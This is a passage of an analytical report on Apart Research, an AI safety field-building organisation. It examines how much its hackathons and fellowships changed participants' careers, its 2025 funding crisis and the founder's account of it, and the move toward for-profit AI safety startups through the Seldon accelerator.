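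If the 9.15% does mean percentage points, it implies about 82 extra careers in AI safety among the 900 people who had taken part by 2023. Two years later, after about 4,000 more participants, Apart could count 30 placements. The comparison is rough because some careers take longer to start and Apart missed others, but people asked at the end of an exciting weekend probably also overestimate how much their lives will change.

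Low response rates can distort even careful surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, October 2024) reported that 78% of the 72 alumni who responded were working on AI alignment, but only 46% of alumni had responded. The true share would be about 36% if none of the others worked on alignment and about 90% if all of them did. Readers can calculate this range because MATS published its response rate, but they can't do the same for Apart's figures.

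### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete list of careers would not show Apart's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its programmes. Someone who enters a safety hackathon is already interested in the subject and might have found a job in the field a year later anyway.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, tried to estimate this difference in *2022 AI alignment course impact*. It counted 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start of the course. After comparing people's plans in 2022 with their answers to a 2024 survey, it concluded that only 20 of the 105 newcomers would not otherwise be in the field. It believed the course had helped the other 85 find useful work sooner. The method relies on people's own accounts of what they would have done without the course, but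 the resulting estimate is much less flattering than the headline count.

The two programmes' success rates aren't comparable, because BlueDot selected its students and taught them for much longer than a weekend. Still, if the same correction applied to Apart, about six of its 30 placements would be people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

Testimonials can help when they describe how something happened. Apart's best example is a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who entered a March 2024 hackathon that Apart ran with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR then hired him. Apart attributes the job largely to the event, which is believable because METR was there. A former fellow's estimate that the Fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress" is harder to assess. He may be right, but he can't observe how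 his career would have gone without it. Apart also chose these stories from a list of its best cases.

Several programmes can also claim the same person. Renan Araujo, who helped fund Apart's 2023 request, had run one of its hackathons for Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian students. One former camper had drifted away from AI governance, came back for the hackathon and used the resulting project to win a fellowship elsewhere. Condor Camp, Apart and the fellowship could each report this as a success, and all three may have been necessary, but adding up their totals would count the same person three times.

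Filling a job also does not necessarily add a researcher to the field. If there are already more capable people than places for them, as the founder of Apollo Research argued, the person Apart helps may take a job that someone almost as good would have had, and the gain is only the difference between the two candidates. Former participants who start organisations may add more, since they create places for other people, though their organisations also compete for funding. Apart names two such participants, the founders of Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security.

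Apart's totals don't capture all of its value. They leave out people who learn in a weekend that safety research isn't for them, and the hundreds of test tasks Apart produced for METR.

Apart already has much of the data for a better estimate. It scores sprint reports, so it could identify authors who narrowly missed the Studio and authors who narrowly got in, then compare their careers two years later. The two groups should be similar, so most of any difference would come from the Studio and what followed it. Measuring the effect of the sprint itself would require a comparison group of people who never attended one. Oversubscribed local sites could create this group by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery and keeping in touch with those not selected.

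## Funding gaps and the turn to companies

Apart's 2022 list of problems included the complaint that AI safety supposedly had plenty of money, yet applicants found it hard to get. Apart had the same trouble in mid-2025, when it asked the public for $954,800, enough to run for about a year, and warned that without funding it would have to "disband a high-functioning team". Kran explained the shortage at length on the EA Forum. By then he was also working on funding AI safety through customers and investors.

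### The 2025 campaign

Apart Research ran the appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, and said its existing money would run out in June. Pay for eight full-time staff was $691,200, nearly three quarters of the budget. Programme costs, mostly travel and conferences, were $156,000. The remaining $107,600 was for overheads, including a fee to Ashgro, the charity that handled Apart's accounting and non-profit status. The whole budget was about 40% more than Apart had raised in the previous twelve months.

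Apart needed $238,700 to keep its research and events going for three months, and $477,400 to reach the end of the year. With only $120,000, it expected to cut back its staff and all its programmes and concentrate on automated tools.

A former sprint participant who had given Apart about $300 the previous December asked on the EA Forum whether Apart had suddenly lost a major grant, why it seemed to have no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too fast. The Manifund page had raised $346 with three weeks to go, and Apart could not collect the money until the total reached $10,000. The donor thought it would be a shame if Apart closed, but wanted other donors to know how it had got into this position.

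### Kran's explanation

Kran distinguished restricted grants, which pay for a particular research project, from general support, which pays for salaries and other running costs. He said Apart could get enough restricted grants from sources such as OpenAI's non-profit and Schmidt Sciences, but general support for field-building came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). An organisation with a single technical agenda therefore had an easier time raising money than one trying to bring in new people.

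The immediate problem was a rejection from LTFF. Apart had been confident of a new grant because it had outperformed its last one. Kran said the application was the second-highest rated of those Apart's contact at the fund handled, and that LTFF rejected it only because the fund was short of money and the request was too large. He found Open Philanthropy harder to understand. He thought Apart had been unlucky with the depth of the reviews it received, and said it usually learned of funders' doubts after the decision, when it was too late to answer them.

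He also listed seven things Apart could have done better. The most serious was growing in line with the funding it had received from 2022 to 2024, a trend that did not continue in 2025. Staying at its mid-2024 size for longer might have been wiser, though he thought the speed of AI development was a reason to grow. Apart had also assumed that funding would rise as AI became more capable, and that good past results would bring new grants.

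The other lessons were mostly about communication. Apart had spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London and explained its work poorly to the EA and AI safety communities. It had started looking too late for donors outside the field, who in Kran's experience take about two years to win over. He said the team had also underestimated how much personal stories matter in grant applications.

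This is largely an admission that Apart grew too fast. Kran did not directly explain the missing reserve, but his account suggests that Apart committed to a larger team before securing its next grant. He still concluded that "we've acted as well as we could", which is hard to reconcile with seven lessons, several of them about decisions within Apart's control.

His argument about rejection is also weak. Kran pointed out that 40 of 60 early investors passed on Amazon, and that funders repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó, whose research later made mRNA vaccines possible. People know these stories because the rejected ideas succeeded, so the examples don't show how often a rejection is a mistake.

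Kran also complained that the field depends on a few donors. He thought early money from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, had made people too willing to close a project when Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Charities in other fields court wealthy donors for years, and some pay their best fundraisers $1.2 million a year. He was still grateful for AI safety's funders, because large foundations can take a year to reply and give no feedback.

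### What the funders have published

All of this is Kran's account of other people's decisions, and the funders' statements support only part of it. Before its first round of 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund said there were many more good projects to support, while "availability and flexibility of funding" for many of them had fallen substantially. This fits Kran's account of a shortage, but the statement does not mention Apart, and a fund with little money still has to choose between applicants.

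Open Philanthropy reports two grants to Apart, totalling $130,050, for four hackathons. It does not say why it did not give more. It gave other training programmes much larger sums. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.04 million in January 2025 for ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists $23.6 million over two years in general support for MATS in May 2025, but the wiki marks that entry as having failed its source check.

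If the MATS figure is roughly right, Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on field-building just before Apart's money ran out. In that case, Apart ran short more because a funder preferred other programmes than because funding was scarce overall. MATS and ARENA are more selective than an open sprint, which may have been part of their appeal, but Open Philanthropy has not said so. Better communication might have changed its mind, or it might have understood Apart well and thought the other programmes were better value.

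The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $294,000 in general support for Apart. If all of that arrived in the year before the campaign, it was about 43% of Apart's income. In the following round, the fund recommended $34.33 million, against an expected $10 million to $20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Apart is not on that announcement's list, but the list covers only "most" of the recommendations, and Apart may not have applied.

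One reader in the forum thread suspected that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support from Apart and that other funders had followed. The reader believed the same had happened to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Another reader disputed that account of the Center but had no information about Apart. A third guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted to move money from early-career programmes to people further along in their careers.

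Kran replied with a correction, writing that Open Philanthropy "has not pulled any funding" and that its few small grants had been pivotal, though he found its lack of support for Apart's growth "somewhat hard to decipher". He had already objected to describing Apart as a programme for undergraduates, estimating that 30% to 40% of sprint participants were mid-career technical people.

### Apart after the campaign

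The campaign's final total isn't publicly clear. The $346 was a partial figure from Manifund, and Apart was also collecting donations through its own website. Apart Research (2025) listed SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as recent funders on the campaign page. Individual pledges shown there were mostly between $10 and $60. Many of the comments came from former participants, including Sprejer, lead author of the paper on AI judges. The comments are good evidence that people valued Apart, but donations on that scale could not pay eight salaries.

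Apart survived, but in November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the campaign budget. That month it appealed for $90,000 for the extra research project manager and $80,000 for someone to publicise its work, which follows from one of Kran's lessons. It was still running sprints in July 2026, but there seems to be no public account of its finances after the appeal.

Apart Research was also changing its leadership during the campaign. The Manifund page lists Kran as a co-founder and adviser, but Apart told a supporter in a reply that he had become chairman of the board and was interim chief executive, mainly to find a replacement. He was also building Seldon, which Apart called a "for-profit sister organization". The campaign page's long list of ways the project might fail doesn't mention the change of chief executive, which someone deciding whether to pay for a year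 of salaries would probably have wanted to know about.

LTFF is now closing. One of its managers writes in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders make many grants for technical safety, career changes and field-building, and that there is strong interest in how to spend billions of dollars donated by AI company employees. Apart is losing one of the three general funders Kran named, but more money may be available overall than when he wrote.

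### AI safety as a business

Kran had been looking beyond philanthropy for more than a year before the campaign. In February 2024, Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* compared more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. The post argued that companies could narrow the gap by selling safety products, and described four areas where they might do so.

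| Area | What a company could sell | Examples in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in deployment | Protection against misuse and illegal output; audits for regulators | Lakera, Apollo Research |
| Interpretability and oversight | Tools for tracing a model's decisions and monitoring incidents | Fiddler, Prometheus |
| Alignment | Safer training data; tests that look for failures before customers find them | IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google DeepMind |
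| AI defence | Cyber defence, hardware audits and tools against misinformation | Darktrace, CrowdStrike, Siemens |

An appendix described three risks. Founders could lose control to investors, so they should raise money late and write company rules that favour themselves. A company's financial incentives could pull its research away from safety. It could also grow too soon, before it had both solved the incentive problem and found a product that people wanted, with $1 million in yearly revenue as a rough test. Kran later listed growing too fast among Apart's own mistakes.

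A commenter replied that the $67 billion must already include a lot of work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability. The commenter said that much of the AI work at their own job was of this kind, though the job had nothing to do with alignment. Kran answered, "You are completely right", and said his main point was that the AI safety field made too little use of commercial markets, while commercial AI already gave reliability and security a healthy priority.

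This concession weakens the argument more than Kran acknowledged. The 270-fold gap depends partly on how "safety" is defined, and the post's examples include large security companies and Google DeepMind, a leading developer of AI models. If the market already pays for enough reliability, a new company selling more of it won't add much. The opportunity is in work that matters for safety and that customers would buy, but nobody yet sells.

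The comparison is also out of date, and there doesn't seem to be a good replacement. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counted nine venture deals in AI safety in part of 2026, averaging $48.8 million. They total about $440 million, already more than the older figure of $250 million. But the source is a market blog, and its categories are broad enough to include LMArena, which ranks AI models by users' votes. The two totals also measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly spending on safety has grown.

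### The startup hackathon

Apart tested the idea with a weekend hackathon for company proposals. The write-up by Kran and Archana Vaidheeswaran, Apart Research's *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, appeared in September 2024. It set three conditions for a useful company:

- Its profit incentive is completely aligned with improving AI safety.
- Its founders have the technical depth to influence how developers deploy human-level AI.
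- It does not compete with the companies building such AI.

The event drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries. Each entry was a four-page report on a problem, a solution and its risks. Proposals included a service for verifying that online content came from a human, and a cryptographic identity system for tracing the actions of AI agents. Another proposal would let AI companies post safety problems with rewards for solving them, much like the bounties Apart had planned for AI Safety Ideas.

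The judges liked the bounty platform but saw why it might fail. Kran wondered which problems would be worth paying for and could be given to strangers without exposing trade secrets. A judge who had launched something similar two years earlier said the supply of small prizes soon ran out. Kran also doubted that robotics companies would outsource the training of their robots, because he would consider that skill a key asset.

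These are sensible business questions. Surprisingly, none of the published comments addresses whether a company would still work on safety if something else became more profitable, although this was the first of the three conditions. The authors were "cautiously optimistic", largely because of participants' enthusiasm. Participants can develop an interesting proposal in a weekend, but they can't establish whether anyone will buy the product or whether it will make AI safer.

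The market for AI safety companies has at least proved real. According to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*, investors have valued Goodfire, an interpretability company that the 2024 post mentioned, at $1.25 billion. Lakera, another company mentioned in the post, has been acquired. The blog suggests that early products for filtering model output may become features of larger security platforms, which would pay off for investors but might not keep anyone focused on severe risks.

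### Seldon Lab

Kran and Finn Metz, who had advised Apart on funding, later founded Seldon, an accelerator in San Francisco. It invests in new AI security companies and helps their founders with products, customers and fundraising. Seldon is a for-profit company, and those who fund it through Manifund receive a right to future shares. It had also received $53,000 from SFF without having to give up shares.

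The first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon Lab says its companies together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with AI developers including xAI and Anthropic. A second batch followed in early 2026, and Seldon Lab announced that six teams would present their work on 16 April. Their projects included autonomous cyber defence for critical infrastructure and new ways of controlling AI systems. Results from this batch have yet to appear.

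When a Manifund commenter asked about the first batch's counterfactual impact, Kran said Seldon had blocked a predatory investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. He also said Seldon had made Workshop Labs' funding round possible, as the company reported, and had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment. He added that it had helped companies become public benefit corporations, whose legal registration includes a social purpose.

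The $565,000, which Kran gave as a minimum, is under 6% of the headline $10 million. It is the more useful figure because good founders might have raised much of the rest without an accelerator. The 40% is a guess about something that did not happen. Most of the other benefits are commercial, and none is a measure of reduced risk. Kran also conceded that Seldon had less effect on the companies' strategic direction because the founders had strong opinions, which he thought were mostly good. This matters because Seldon lists companies drifting away from safety-critical problems among its likely failures.

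Seldon Lab's promotional claims are much bolder. An event page predicted that security for human-level AI would become "the second largest industry in history". Even if it did, the industry's sales would be a poor measure of how much safer AI had become.

### Customers or funders

The main objection to safety companies is that customers may distort a company's aims more than donors distort a charity's. One AI safety career adviser, answering a common question from clients rather than replying to Kran, recommends trying a non-profit first. Charities bend their work to please funders, who usually want to improve the world too, whereas customers mostly want something that helps them right away.

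Some safety work is easier to fund through companies than the rest. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot leaking account details because a leak would hurt the bank. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers. Regulation could create some of the missing demand, and the February 2024 post predicted that new laws would require extensive auditing and monitoring.

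Others have made the case for companies separately from Kran. *AI Safety Needs Startups* argues that a company within the AI supply chain learns which safety measures are useful and can deliver them directly to users, and that it has better access to capital and talent than a charity. Andon Labs complains that AI safety has far more researchers and philosophers than entrepreneurs, and tells technical people that they would make more difference by starting a company than by joining a big lab. Andon Labs was part of Seldon's first batch, so it is not a neutral source.

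Commenters on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* worry about investors as well as customers, since founders may choose the work that is easiest to fund. One prefers public benefit corporations to the voluntary "B Corp" certificate because the legal form puts obligations on directors. Seldon's help with re-incorporation therefore has some practical effect, though it gives customers no new reason to pay for safety.

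Kran's experience at Apart suggests that the distortion from donors isn't always slight. He said Apart would have been easier to fund if it had concentrated on popular research agendas, but it chose neglected ones instead. A charity with three possible funders may have less freedom than a company with hundreds of customers. But a safety company that sells mainly to a handful of AI developers has the same problem, and may also have to tell those customers that their models are unsafe.

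Commercial money also does little to support open entry to the field. Companies will sometimes pay for a hackathon on a subject they care about, and Apart offers this to partners. Few would pay for six months of supervision for a stranger who may then work for someone else.
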